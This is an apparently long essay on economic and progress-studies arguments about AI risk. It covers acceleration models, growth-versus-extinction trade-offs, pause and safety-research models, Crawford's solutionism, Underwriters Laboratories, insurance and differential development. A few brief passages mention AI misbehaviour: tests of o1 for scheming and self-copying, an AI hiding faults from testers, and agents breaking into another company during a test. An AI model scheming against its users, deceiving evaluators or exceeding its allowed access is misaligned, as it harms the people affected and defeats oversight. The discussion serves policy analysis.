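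The Kuznets curve also depends on people still being in charge when it is time to spend on safety. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, restrict the result to an economy that humans still run. If a transformative AI's values become fixed before anyone realizes that growing consumption raises the risk, the correction may never come. By contrast, a polluted city can still clean its air after it gets rich.

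### When speed itself is dangerous

In the analysis so far, the hazard depends on the level of technology rather than how fast it advances. This assumption fits nuclear weapons, which are dangerous as long as they exist. It fits frontier AI less well, because a company that releases a new model every two months has less time to test each one than a company that releases one a year.

Let *s* be the speed of progress, with today's speed as 1, and suppose the yearly hazard is proportional to s^k. Covering a given stretch of technology takes time proportional to 1/s, so total risk over that stretch is proportional to s^k × 1/s, or s^(k−1). Acceleration lowers total risk if *k* is below 1 and raises it if *k* is above 1.

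In the earlier example, a society spent 20 years at a hazard of 0.1% a year. The table shows what happens if it goes four times as fast and gets through that period in five years.

| k | Yearly hazard at four times the speed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| 1.5 | 0.8% | 3.9% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 7.7% |

Quadrupling the speed cuts the total risk from 2% to 0.5% if *k* is 0 and raises it to roughly 8% if *k* is 2. Nobody has measured *k* for AI. It would be low if each new model carried a fixed risk that testing could do little to reduce, and high if safety depended mostly on having time to learn what went wrong with the last model.

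Trammell and Aschenbrenner study the same problem, which they call "transition risk", and write the exponent as ζ. Without a policy response, their threshold is also 1. When society is already making sacrifices for safety, they find that the threshold rises to 1 + β/(γ − 1). Their simulation uses a β of 2 and a γ of 1.5, which gives a threshold of 5 and would make acceleration safer in a much wider range of cases.

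The threshold is higher largely because of a convenient assumption that one sacrifice can protect against many dangerous experiments at once. This is true of monitoring sewage for new diseases, which costs the same whether one laboratory or ten are doing risky work, but not of protective equipment, because every laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their formula exaggerates the effect and that their treatment is "in no sense a thorough study" of growth and transition risk. The threshold also stays at 1 until the sacrifices begin, which is still about 25 years away in their simulation.

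The December 2025 version is clearer about the harm speed can do. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a post on a business blog, faster growth increases transition risk if the hazard rate rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. There may then be a safest speed, which is above zero as long as existing technology poses any danger, because stagnation means living with that danger forever.

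Even if the safest speed is above zero, it can easily be slower than today's. Suppose existing technology adds a hazard of 0.1% a year at any speed, while new work adds a hazard that is 0.1% a year at today's speed and rises with the square of the speed. The total risk over a given amount of progress is then proportional to 1/s + s, where s is the speed as a multiple of today's, so today's speed is the safest. The safest speed would be twice today's if existing technology were four times as dangerous, and half today's if new work were four times as dangerous.

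2PM concludes that slower progress is safer only "under extremely narrow conditions" and that the way to deal with risk is to outrun it. But the condition in the passage it quotes is that *k* is above 1, which is not narrow.

### All technology or AI alone

The biggest gap between Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model and the argument about AI is that the model speeds up every technology at once. Their 2024 abstract calls this a "sector-neutral acceleration". Vaccines, safety tools, disease monitoring and dangerous inventions all arrive earlier, in the same order and with the same spacing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say directly that their result does not cover bringing some technologies forward without the others.

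They also give an example in which an unbalanced acceleration is fatal. Protective measures improve on a fixed timetable, multiplying the hazard by 1/(1 + t)² after *t* years. Dangerous technology grows as (1 + t) raised to some power. If the power is 0.5, cumulative risk is 2, which leaves a 14% chance of survival. If faster growth in dangerous technology raises the power to 1.5 and protection keeps to its timetable, cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

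Speeding up frontier AI alone looks more like this example than like the main result. Legislatures won't pass laws faster because a new AI model came out early. AI is a general technology, so it will probably speed up vaccines, monitoring and even safety research to some extent. But that protection will arrive later than the AI, because it takes time to run trials and build factories. The delay may be tolerable for dangers that come from other technologies, but if the danger is the AI itself, the protection has to be in place when the AI arrives. Whether anyone can steer technology field by field is outside the scope of the economic model, because all the fields in it advance together.

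### How Pethokoukis used the model

In January 2025, Pethokoukis discussed the paper in *AI acceleration* (Faster, Please!), whose subtitle calls acceleration the solution to AI risk. He explains both mechanisms well. If developing AI safely takes ten steps, he writes, taking them in five years instead of 20 shortens the exposure to danger. He also explains that richer countries can afford more safety, and he describes the Kuznets curve accurately. He ends by claiming that slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all.

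That conclusion is about AI, but the paper is about technology in general. Pethokoukis nearly notices this when he describes the paper's core argument as a warning against "broad-based" deceleration compared with targeted regulation. But a pause in training frontier models is about as targeted as a slowdown can be.

He also leaves out transition risk, which has its own section in the paper. Taking his ten steps quickly is safer only if hurrying doesn't make each step much more dangerous. The January 2025 slides give building an AI with unknown but immediate impact as an example of when it might. He says early nuclear weapons were more dangerous than today's because they had fewer safety protocols. That is true, but people developed those protocols over decades of experience, so the example suggests that time spent with a technology can make it safer.

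The piece also gives little idea of how strict regulation becomes in the model. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that they aren't arguing against rules on the use of risky technologies. One of the main ways growth lowers risk in their model is that it "hastens the day when regulation is severe." They note that Andreessen might be read as wanting sacrifices for safety never to go far, and say that their paper gives no reason for that view. Pethokoukis says that richer countries invest more in safety measures and regulations, and sometimes overdo it, but he doesn't mention how large the sacrifices in the model are. His long quotation from the paper ends with a sentence saying that people should manage risks instead of trying to slow progress, but that sentence isn't in the introduction of the December 2024 version, where the rest of the passage comes from.

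He is fairer elsewhere in the piece. He reports Aschenbrenner's own warning that racing through an explosion in AI capability because of international competition would create extreme risks, and he notes that Charles Jones reaches a different conclusion. The paper gives him some support, since it ends by advising people to back safety measures only when these are targeted and do little harm to overall progress. Others in his movement draw more cautious conclusions from the same considerations. *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, a post on the Progress Forum, agrees that standing still is risky but says it is still debatable whether to accelerate, steer or shut everything down.

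### How much risk growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that his model is the case where *k* equals 1, which means that a given advance in AI carries the same risk whether it takes one year or ten. Speed therefore has no effect on survival, and society in the model has to decide how far to advance AI before stopping.

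An example with round numbers follows his set-up. AI raises consumption by 10% a year for as long as people use it, and each year of use carries a 1% chance of extinction. Society can stop at any time and keep what it has gained. It wants the highest value of the chance of surviving multiplied by how good life is afterwards. At the start, a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption. (For comparison, Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an American estimate of about five.)

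One more year of AI adds a gain worth 10% of consumption and brings a 1% chance of extinction. People should stop when life is worth ten times consumption, because the expected loss is then also 10% of consumption. The value of life relative to consumption rises as people get richer, and γ determines how fast.

| γ | Years of AI before stopping | Consumption at the end | Chance of extinction along the way | Largest one-off risk worth taking for unlimited wealth |
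|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 times | 33% | Anything short of certainty |
| 1.5 | 8.1 | 2.3 times | 7.8% | 25% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4.4% | 14% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2.4% | 8% |

Under log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, so there is always more to gain. A society with these preferences would accept a one-in-three chance of killing everyone to become 55 times as rich. With a γ of 2, it would stop taking the risk after less than five years, and even infinite wealth wouldn't justify a risk above 14%. The two results differ only in the assumption about how much additional wealth improves the well-being of people who are already rich, which economists have never settled.

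The answer also depends heavily on the hazard. If it were 2% a year instead of 1%, people should stop when life is worth five times consumption. Life is already worth six times consumption, so they should never start, whatever the value of γ.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, society survives only if γ is above 1, but at those values people in Jones's model should accept very little risk for the sake of growth. This is a problem for anyone who uses the Kuznets curve to argue for faster AI, because the preferences that would make a rich society careful would also make it stop a dangerous AI early.

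Longer lives change the result, as Pethokoukis notes in his aside on Jones. An extra year of life doesn't lose its value the way an extra dollar does. Suppose AI halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5% and adds nothing to consumption, and people discount the future by 1% a year. A life is then worth a third more, and a one-off extinction risk of up to 25% is worth taking, whether γ is 1 or 3. So when γ is 2, halving the death rate justifies more risk than unlimited wealth does.

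Like Bostrom's recent calculation, this one counts only people who are alive now. It also assumes that the better medicine has to come from the dangerous AI. If ordinary research or today's models could provide half of it, those gains would be no reason to take the risk. And the example offers only a choice between going on and stopping, with no way to make AI safer first. Jones takes up that option in a follow-up, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*

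### Models of AI alone

Some models from 2026 cover only the last stretch of AI development, rather than technology in general. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the period from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top human experts at practically everything. Without restraint, this period lasts 18 months in the model and has a 75% chance of ending in a loss of human control. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project, one of the more worried forecasting groups.

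In Gan's analysis, an AI model of a given capability poses a risk for every month it is in the world, and advancing to a stronger model adds a further risk that doesn't depend on speed. With only these two risks, a slowdown adds months of exposure and removes no danger, which is consistent with Trammell and Aschenbrenner. But the company Gan describes can also use its computing power for safety research, and what it learns makes every later model safer. Whether a delay helps therefore depends on how the company uses it. If it pauses and uses all its computers to serve customers, it learns nothing about safety and the exposure still adds up.

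Gan then tests whether a regulator could promise both a monthly risk limit of about 1% and a delay of no more than 12 months. By the end, the unprotected risk would be about 57 times the limit, so safety research would have to halve it nearly six times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. Including the delay, 30 months are available. The plan is feasible in theory, but only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes in the central case.

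The best policy Gan finds is to do the safety research first and then follow the original course of development after a delay. The delay sacrifices less than it seems to because computing power keeps growing. If it quadruples in a year, a company that starts a year late can keep to the original pace with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the rest for more safety work. One version of the plan reduces the risk from 75% to 8%, even when safety research is barely productive enough for the plan to work. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, and all of it in the first two.

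These results depend on inputs that are judgements. Gan says that nobody has measured how much risk a month of safety research removes. Two related papers, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), for example, assume that a pause early in the same period, with safety research continuing as usual, lowers the risk from 75% to 40%. The 40% is the AI Futures Project's judgement about a different policy. Both papers say that applying it to a pause is an assumption, so they are not evidence that pauses work.

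A regulator might do better with a rule that doesn't require knowing *k* in advance. According to Gan, the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo showed in 2026 that an adaptive speed limit, which changes as people learn how dangerous a technology is, gives the best worst-case guarantee. Such a rule would suit someone who shares Cowen's doubts about forecasting, and it allows faster progress when the evidence on safety is good.

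## Safety as a product of progress

Economists who model growth and risk assume that a rich society can buy safety, but they don't explain how people create it. Jason Crawford has looked for the answer in the history of particular technologies. He thinks engineers, scientists and institutions produced much of today's safety, often by fixing problems caused by earlier inventions, and he expects them to do the same with AI.

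### Solutionism

In *Progress happens because solutions create new problems to solve*, a chapter of his book *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, Crawford calls his attitude solutionism. A solutionist accepts that new technologies do harm, investigates at the first sign of trouble and works on a remedy. Remedies can be social as well as technical. Seat belts and divided highways made roads safer, and so did driving tests and campaigns against drunk driving. Crawford finished publishing the book online in October 2025, and MIT Press plans to release a revised version.

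Crawford's *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, published by The Roots of Progress, is for people who like technology and feel tempted to dismiss talk of AI doom. He asks them to work out what they would think about it if there were no political fight. He says they can take safety seriously without believing that AI will develop its own goals, because a simple bug in software that runs planes or power plants could cause a disaster. He also makes a tactical argument that the public is already worried and will accept some other plan if nobody offers one that lets AI development continue. He fears a new agency that demands proof of safety before approving anything, as happened with nuclear power.

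In the Future of Life Institute's *Jason Crawford on Progress and Risks from AI*, a podcast interview with Gus Docker, Crawford gave the chemist William Crookes as an example of a solutionist. In 1898 Crookes warned that the world was using up its natural fertilizer and would face famine. He called for chemists to find a way to take nitrogen from the air, not for a smaller population, and they did so within about 20 years. The example supports Crawford's case well because people acted before anyone had to starve. But chemists could fail many times without endangering everyone, and Crookes could measure the danger by comparing how fast the world used fertilizer with how fast nature replaced it. It's much harder to measure how close an AI system is to escaping control.

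Crawford also says there is no trade-off between safety and progress, because safety is part of progress. He admits in the same chapter that testing makes new drugs arrive more slowly, but he thinks a slower supply of safe drugs is better progress than a faster supply of dangerous ones. That is a sensible use of the word, but it doesn't settle how fast to develop AI. On the same reasoning, a year's pause would count as progress if it improved safety enough. Crawford accepts this in biology. Genetic engineers stopped certain experiments for eight months while they prepared the 1975 Asilomar conference, where they agreed on safety procedures. Crawford told the Future of Life Institute that he doesn't think this slowed the field overall.

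Docker asked Crawford about four ways of looking at AI from one of Crawford's essays. AI might be software with bugs, a complex system that fails unpredictably (as finance did in 2008), an agent whose interests differ from its owner's, or something like a new species. Crawford certainly expects complex-system failures and some trouble with agents. He compares the agent problem to a technology company that promotes managers for launching products and ends up with too many products that nobody maintains. He is much more sceptical of the new-species view. When Docker asked whether people could control an agent more intelligent than themselves, Crawford saw why it would be difficult but wasn't convinced it was impossible.

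### Underwriters Laboratories

According to Crawford, electric light caused more fires at first, though people had expected it to prevent them because it replaced candles and oil lamps. Insurers lost heavily on buildings they had thought safe, and some suspected a wave of arson. By the early 1890s they had found the real causes, such as exposed wiring and unsafe heating elements. One insurance executive remembered that petroleum had started some of the greatest fires when it was new, until insurers learned enough to write rules for using it. He proposed doing the same for electricity. The fire insurance companies then sponsored a technical organisation, Underwriters Laboratories (UL), to develop standards and test products against them.

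UL's engineers bent and stretched electrical wire, measured its copper and rubber, and put it in water to see whether current leaked. They also tested for misuse, such as boys pushing small objects into a machine. They stood a toaster meant to sell for ten cents on a bare pine board, with a square of asbestos in place of the bread, and it was in flames within six minutes. They tested building columns in a furnace while a hydraulic ram pressed down on them with the weight of many storeys.

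Besides testing the samples manufacturers sent, Underwriters Laboratories (UL) bought products on the open market and inspected hundreds of factories. Buyers trusted the UL label enough to pay considerably more for products that carried it, which gave manufacturers a reason to pay for the tests. By 1923, after 30 years, UL had tested over 35,000 types of electrical appliance and was labelling more than half a billion items a year.

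In his exchange with Collier, Crawford says only UL's work made it possible to reduce fires dramatically. His evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. He relies heavily on two books by Harry Chase Brearley, one about UL and the other about the fire insurers' national board, and he gives no fire rates from before and after the testing began. People were also giving up open flames during those years. Still, a test that keeps toasters that catch fire out of the shops must prevent some fires, and Crawford notes that arson now causes more fires than either electronics or appliances.

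His chapter has two other cases that bear on AI. In 1938 Congress first required drug companies to test their products for safety before selling them, but it couldn't tell the companies how many animals to use or how long to watch them. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spent two decades working that out. In their 1959 guidelines, they called for testing on at least three species, one of them not a rodent, and warned researchers to treat a slightly altered chemical as a new drug. A government that orders AI companies to test their models may also find that nobody yet knows how to do it well.

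The other case is smog. In 1954 Eugene Houdry, an engineer who had helped develop oil refining, demonstrated a catalytic device for cleaning exhaust. Catalytic converters became standard on new cars only in 1975, after clean air laws had forced manufacturers to cut emissions. By the early 1980s, emissions of hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide were 96% below their 1960s levels. Some of the delay was technical, since engineers still needed catalysts that could survive years of heat and vibration. But the car companies began intense research only when the law required results. Crawford tells the story to honour the engineers, but it is at least as good an argument for regulation.

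### Testing AI like a toaster

Crawford calls METR, the group that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, a kind of Underwriters Laboratories for AI. In the *Manifesto*, he describes tests of whether OpenAI's o1 model would help with crimes or weapons, carry out cyberattacks, copy itself to another system, or scheme against its user. He rightly says this is far more care than the makers of the first cars took.

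UL had an easier job, though. A toaster has one use and cannot hide a fault from an inspector. An AI system might hide one, so testers look for scheming. People also connect AI models to other software after testing, and Crawford himself said on the podcast that developers should think hard about what they connect the systems to. UL could also burn a column in its own furnace without endangering the neighbours, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into another company during a test.

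A bad product is also easier to withdraw than a bad model. In 1937 a toxic medicine killed over 100 people before FDA field agents tracked down the remaining supplies. If a company publishes a model's trained weights and thousands of people copy them, no agency can track down every copy.

### Insurance and bug bounties

UL grew out of an industry that was already losing money on fires. Docker asked Crawford whether the law should make AI companies carry insurance for the damage they cause. Crawford told the Future of Life Institute that this would help if lawmakers defined liability properly, but that no single measure would solve the whole problem.

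His condition about liability matters because fire insurers had to pay when a customer's building burned, whoever was to blame, whereas an AI company's liability insurer pays only if the company is legally responsible. A draft report by a California working group on AI had suggested that insurance alone would make companies bear the costs they impose on others. Weil and Arnold (2025) objected on these grounds that insurance probably won't do this without liability.

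Ordinary harms from AI happen repeatedly, which gives insurers the data they need to price the risk. According to AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), seven families sued AI developers in November 2025, alleging that chatbots had induced psychosis and encouraged suicide. Courts can resolve such cases, and insurers can then estimate how often similar ones will arise and charge careless companies more.

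Companies have less incentive to prevent the largest risks, because their shareholders can lose only what the company is worth. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion a year, but the shareholders' expected loss is only $5 billion, so they have reason to spend only a twentieth as much on prevention as the danger warrants. An insurance policy with a limit of a few billion dollars would change this very little.

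AI Frontiers proposes catastrophe bonds for the extreme cases. Investors put up money in advance and earn interest, but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. They would want to know how dangerous the company was, and would demand more interest from a reckless one. The bonds bring in more money than ordinary insurers have and could put a price on disasters that have never happened. The scheme still depends on investors judging those disasters correctly, and it can't compensate anyone for extinction.

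Insurance might help with the simpler problem of who chooses the tester. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that developers who pick their own safety auditors create a conflict of interest, and that insurers would judge the risk with their own capital at stake. Fire insurers also had capital at stake when they sponsored UL. Another article from the institute, whose author works for an AI insurance start-up, acknowledges that outside checks could become a box-ticking exercise. That is most likely where claims are so rare that a lazy insurer can do well for years.

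Supporters of AI insurance also cite car safety. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* says that insurers founded a highway safety institute in 1959, almost a decade before the federal government acted, and credits it with contributing to a 90% drop in deaths per mile over the century. The institute can't explain the part of the drop that came before 1959. Cars had also been killing people for half a century by then, so crash researchers had many deaths to learn from.

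Docker also suggested that a philanthropist could fund bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting security flaws. Crawford liked the idea, and software companies already pay such rewards. They work well when the finder can demonstrate the flaw, the company can fix it, and the reward is attractive compared with what the finder could steal. They suit methods of getting a chatbot to give out forbidden instructions fairly well, but not hidden tendencies that appear only once an AI system has real power, because nobody can demonstrate those safely. Rewards also won't attract someone who wants to use a flaw to kill people.

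### Choosing what comes first

Differential technological development aims to prevent some accidents before there are any to learn from, by having the protection ready when the danger arrives. Suppose a dangerous technology will appear in ten years and the defence against it in 15. Assume, for simplicity, that once the technology exists, the chance of catastrophe is 1% a year without the defence and zero with it.

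| | Danger arrives | Defence arrives | Years without defence | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present course | Year 10 | Year 15 | 5 | 4.9% |
| Both five years sooner | Year 5 | Year 10 | 5 | 4.9% |
| Defence five years sooner | Year 10 | Year 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Danger five years later | Year 15 | Year 15 | 0 | 0% |

Speeding up the defence and delaying the danger close the gap equally well. But a delay also postpones any benefits of the dangerous technology, so someone who values progress will prefer a faster defence where possible.

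In their exchange, Collier and Crawford disagree less about this principle than about how people use it. Collier reads Crawford's defence of progress as implying that society can only speed progress up or slow it down. If society can also steer progress, she says, it might do better to pursue vaccines for neglected tropical diseases than tools that help people make bioweapons. Crawford agrees that society should steer, but has doubts about the details. Even people who could identify harmful technologies in advance would still need to know which programmes promote better ones. In 2024 he thought that vague support for the principle was already turning into general calls to slow AI down.

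Collier points out that Nick Bostrom proposed the idea because he thought people couldn't stop dangerous technologies, so they should at least try to steer them. She says it involves building things at least as much as holding them back. Her model is the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who works on security for DNA synthesis machines, detecting viruses in wastewater, and germicidal light. Very little of this work is regulation. Crawford admires it too, so the two already agree on the beginnings of a list for biology.

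For AI, Collier mentions better safety evaluations and methods of getting useful work out of potentially dangerous systems. These are harder to develop before the danger exists. Crawford told the Future of Life Institute that a field needs either data or a rigorous theory to make progress, an argument he credits to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. AI safety had neither for decades, until capable models gave researchers something to experiment on. If that's right, much of the protection can't be developed before capable models exist. Researchers can still develop it between generations of models, but only if the gap is long enough.

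### The Launch Sequence

In August 2025, 14 months after Crawford complained that he heard little analysis of specific fields, the Institute for Progress published *The Launch Sequence*, a collection of project proposals. It gives two reasons for the collection: companies may not deliver AI's benefits to science by themselves, or not quickly enough, and they lack sufficient incentives to deal with AI's risks.

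In the foreword to *Preparing for Launch*, Fist, Burga and Hwang (2025) invite people to build the projects. Their guiding principles include not neglecting what is lost when progress stalls, and adapting to deep uncertainty while working to reduce it. The second principle is a more practical response to uncertainty than Cowen's, since he mostly advises people to accept it and go ahead.

alejoacelas (2025), in *16 Concrete, Ambitious AI Project Proposals for Science and Security*, lists the essays. One, by Simon Grimm, is about finding new diseases with metagenomics. An ordinary test looks for a pathogen that doctors already know. Metagenomics reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage, so it can pick up a pathogen that nobody was looking for. Most of what it reads comes from harmless microbes, and an AI system has to learn what a normal sample looks like before it can recognise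 a strange one. Grimm's essay is about how to generate the data that reliable detection would require.

Early detection is valuable because infections multiply. If cases double every three days, finding an outbreak 12 days sooner means finding it when it is a sixteenth of the size. The whole population benefits, including people who paid nothing, so a company would struggle to make money from it. Early detection also helps defenders much more than attackers, and it doesn't require predicting which virus is coming. That fits with Crawford's view of COVID, which he thinks was beaten by general tools such as genetic sequencing and mRNA vaccines rather than by prior knowledge of coronaviruses in particular. People would still need vaccines and protective equipment to respond to a warning.

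Another project shows how hard it can be to tell a protective technology from a dangerous one. *16 Concrete, Ambitious AI Project Proposals for Science and Security* proposes mapping the connections between nerve cells in the mammalian brain, known as its connectome, to help solve problems in neuroscience, psychology and the robustness of AI. Brains are the best examples we have of flexible intelligence, so this map might help researchers build AI systems that behave reliably in new situations, but it might also help them build more capable ones. To justify the project as differential development, its supporters have to argue that it will help safety more than capability and that the map will be ready in time to matter.

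*The Launch Sequence* meets Crawford's demand for specifics better than a general appeal to steer technology does, and the institute has since asked for proposals for another round. Because it is a collection of things to build, it would satisfy people who think the defences can catch up if someone pays for them. It does less for people who think frontier AI is moving too fast for that, since faster pathogen detection, for example, doesn't give anyone more time to study a new model.

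### When the first accident is final

In his argument for solutionism, Crawford calls learning from disasters a reliable path to safety, but acknowledges that "people had to die before safety measures were put in place." The larger difficulty is that this path works only if enough people survive a disaster to adopt such measures.

Suppose engineers need to see 20 serious accidents before they can control a technology. If each accident has a 1% chance of destroying civilization, the chance that civilization survives all 20 is 82%. If each has a 5% chance, it falls to 36%. If the risk stays at 5% but the first five accidents teach engineers enough to prevent the rest, it rises to 77%. Trial and error can therefore be a good method even with a dangerous technology, if small accidents come first and resemble the large ones.

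Michael Nielsen, a scientist who worked on AI in the early 2010s and wrote a book about neural networks, doubts that this will continue to hold, though he is very sympathetic to progress. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) says that people have done surprisingly well at solving the problems their inventions caused, and that he would probably leave the matter to later generations if artificial superintelligence were not in prospect. The prospect of superintelligence led him to consider changing careers or becoming an anti-AI activist.

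His main concern is what he calls a recipe for ruin, a simple, inexpensive set of instructions that a small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity, for example by starting a pandemic. Researchers have already accidentally made mousepox far more lethal, and later work produced a version that killed even vaccinated mice. If everyone on Earth could follow such a recipe and only one person in 100 million wanted to, about 80 people would have to be stopped.

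UL's methods offer little help with those 80 people. Its engineers tested for carelessness and mischief, and although a well-made lamp won't start a fire by itself, someone can still burn down a house on purpose. For the same reason, Nielsen thinks it would be a mistake to relax if AI turned out to be obedient. A perfectly aligned superintelligence could still do enormous damage for a doomsday cult such as Aum Shinrikyo. He thinks the danger comes from how much power the system confers, whether or not a person directs it.

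Nielsen believes that people will probably find recipes for ruin if research continues under present institutions, and that superintelligence would greatly speed this up. He doesn't argue for either belief in detail. He says his confidence comes partly from a sense of how much about the physical world is still undiscovered, which physicists and chemists tend to have and economists may lack. This is weak evidence, as he partly admits when he says it is reasonable to demand more than intuition. But he explains why better evidence is hard to get. Any route to catastrophe that someone can describe in detail today didn't take superhuman intelligence to find, and people who know of a plausible route have good reasons not to publish it.

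Whether something is a recipe for ruin also depends on what defences exist. Nielsen's example is whether a country builds an effective missile shield before or after many countries have long-range missiles. This supports differential development, because a pathogen that would ruin one society might do little harm to another with good detection and clean indoor air. But he thinks there may be recipes that no defence can stop, and that the only protection against those would be to suppress the research that leads to them. He quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs."

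A commenter on *A plea for solutionism on AI safety* distinguishes two forms of what Crawford calls solutionism. Optimistic solutionists think safety is fairly easy and mistakes are mild, so they proceed while watching for trouble. Pessimistic solutionists think building safe AI is possible but full of traps, and that one mistake could doom everyone, so they might want a single careful institution to build it very slowly and a ban on anyone going faster. Both are trying to solve the problem, so solutionism by itself doesn't favour speed.

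Crawford answered a question much like Nielsen's on the Future of Life Institute podcast. Docker found it suspiciously lucky that every technology should turn out to be controllable after enough trial and error. Crawford replied that it wasn't luck, because people can conquer almost anything given enough intelligence and work. He accepts that certain experiments are too dangerous, such as deliberately making viruses worse, and he might remove the smallpox genome from the internet. But he had never seen a whole field, such as AI or genetic engineering, that people ought to abandon, though he couldn't prove that there would never be one.

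That answer assumes people will have enough time to do the work. Docker asked Crawford whether AI might move too quickly to allow the years of experiment that engineers had with cars. Crawford replied that people had never worried about a technology's safety so early, and that he didn't see how they could have started sooner. An early start helps, but it doesn't show that the research will finish in time, and Crawford had just said that AI safety made little progress in those early decades because researchers had so little to work with. The pace of development is one of the things that matter most to Nielsen's objection, but earlier in the conversation Crawford had said it wasn't obvious to him that pace had much effect on safety, though he hadn't thought about it deeply.

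Crawford's better reply is that people no longer wait for deaths before they address a danger. They tested self-driving cars extensively before putting them on the road in large numbers, and genetic engineers agreed on precautions while their technique was still confined to the laboratory. He also suspects that risk rises and then falls as technology advances, as it did with road deaths, and that the world may now be near the peak. If so, foresight only has to work for a limited period. But he also gives X-rays as an example of an unforeseen danger. Technicians used to check their machines by X-raying their own hands, because nobody had reason to think that something they couldn't see or feel would hurt them. Some later had their hands amputated. The injuries came one person at a time, so everyone else could learn to use shielding.

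He ends his chapter by telling scientists and engineers that they see the dangers first and that it is up to them to judge when a technology is ready. That worked at Asilomar, where the people who noticed the danger were the ones doing the experiments. Relying on their judgment gives less protection if a single company judges wrongly and the mistake can't be undone, and hardly any against a person who finds a recipe for ruin and wants to use it.

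## What abundance writers want from AI

Crawford trusts engineers to judge a new technology, but Klein and Thompson care more about what people will use it for and want governments to have a large say in that. Most of their evidence comes from housing, clean energy and vaccines, and not all of it applies to AI.

### The future at the start of *Abundance*

Klein and Thompson's book opens in an imagined future that AI has helped make rich. Most people do what used to be a full week's work in a few days, take more holidays and earn as much as before. Revolving Door Project's *Don't Listen to Ezra Klein* (2025) quotes the book's explanation that AI draws on the collective knowledge of humanity, "and so its profits are shared."

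Nothing in this passage requires superintelligence. If "a few days" means three, each day's work produces two thirds more than it did in a five-day week. Productivity growth of 2% a year would achieve that in about 26 years. Sharing the gain is harder. If the companies that owned the AI kept half of it, workers would earn only a third more per day and would have to work 3.75 days to match their old weekly pay.

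The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence on government, objects that the book skips the steps that would get companies to give up the money. It asks whether the passage is a disguised argument for nationalising the big technology firms. It also said in October 2025 that AI companies were losing money and had no profits to share, though that may change. The first objection is more lasting. People may well have a moral claim on systems that learned from their writing, but nobody gets a dividend until a government passes a tax or takes a stake in the companies. As Farrell reads them, Klein and Thompson put scarcity ahead of conflict, which may be why they treat this conflict so briefly.

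### From building to directing

Klein and Thompson want the government to do more than stop blocking AI, because they think some of the most useful inventions need government help as well as permission. Thompson's main example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that helped to produce Covid vaccines in ten months. In *Derek Thompson on Abundance and a New Political Order* (DiResta, Frazier and colleagues, 2025), he said that officials backed several vaccine technologies without knowing which would succeed, and paid companies to speed up their trials. They also hired the glassmaker Corning to develop vials that wouldn't shatter in extreme cold. The government then bought the doses and gave them away. Thompson calls a government that works this way a "bottleneck detective" because it picks a goal and then looks for whatever stands in the way.

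Companies supply what somebody will pay for, so removing rules mostly gets people more of what they already buy. Thompson says that clean energy needs public policy because markets don't account for pollution, while governments can. The same applies to AI. It can do many kinds of work, and its owners will tend to use it for the kinds that pay. If a government wants treatments for rare diseases, or wants its benefits office to answer questions correctly, it has to make that a goal and pay for the data, the trials or the finished product.

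Warp Speed was an unusually easy case, though. Almost everyone wanted a vaccine, and a trial could show whether one worked. People disagree much more about what they want AI to do in schools or courts, and no trial will settle that.

### Klein's alarm in 2023

Klein wrote about AI in a darker mood two years before the book came out. In *This Changes Everything*, his *New York Times* column of 12 March, Klein (2023) asked readers to try living for a few minutes with the possibility that AI is, as the head of Google had said, more profound than electricity or fire.

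Klein had been visiting AI developers since he moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2018, and he found it strange how freely they talked about disaster. In a 2022 survey, AI experts' median estimate was a 10% chance that people would fail to control advanced AI and that humanity would die out or permanently lose its power as a result. When Klein asked developers why they carried on, many of them eventually said they felt a responsibility to bring this new form of intelligence into the world. He compared them to people who cast spells without knowing what will come through the portal.

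He also thought that nobody understood the systems. Engineers could describe the general method, predicting the next word from patterns in training data, but nobody would learn anything from a printout of the billions of calculations behind one answer. He didn't think AI was just the latest craze after cryptocurrency. Cryptocurrency's promises were about an unlikely future, whereas an AI system had already predicted the structures of tens of thousands of proteins.

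Most of the column is about speed. Klein recalled the early weeks of Covid, when policy had to change as fast as the virus multiplied, and he suspected that some of the political damage since then came from that rush. People need time to deliberate, and they might not have it with AI. *Ezra Klein with Willy Walker on AI*, from the Sun Valley Writers' Conference, quotes his fear that change would soon be "far faster than is safe for society."

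Cowen's essay on radical uncertainty, from the same month, starts from nearly the same premise as Klein's but urges society to go ahead with AI. Klein concluded that society must either adapt much faster or make a collective, enforceable decision to slow AI down, and that even both might not be enough. He rejected the idea that slowing down is impossible. He wrote that each company and each country says others will speed up if it stops, then uses this fatalism as an excuse to accelerate. But he didn't say who could enforce a slowdown, and without an answer, the developers' fatalism is partly accurate. He proposed more specific rules later.

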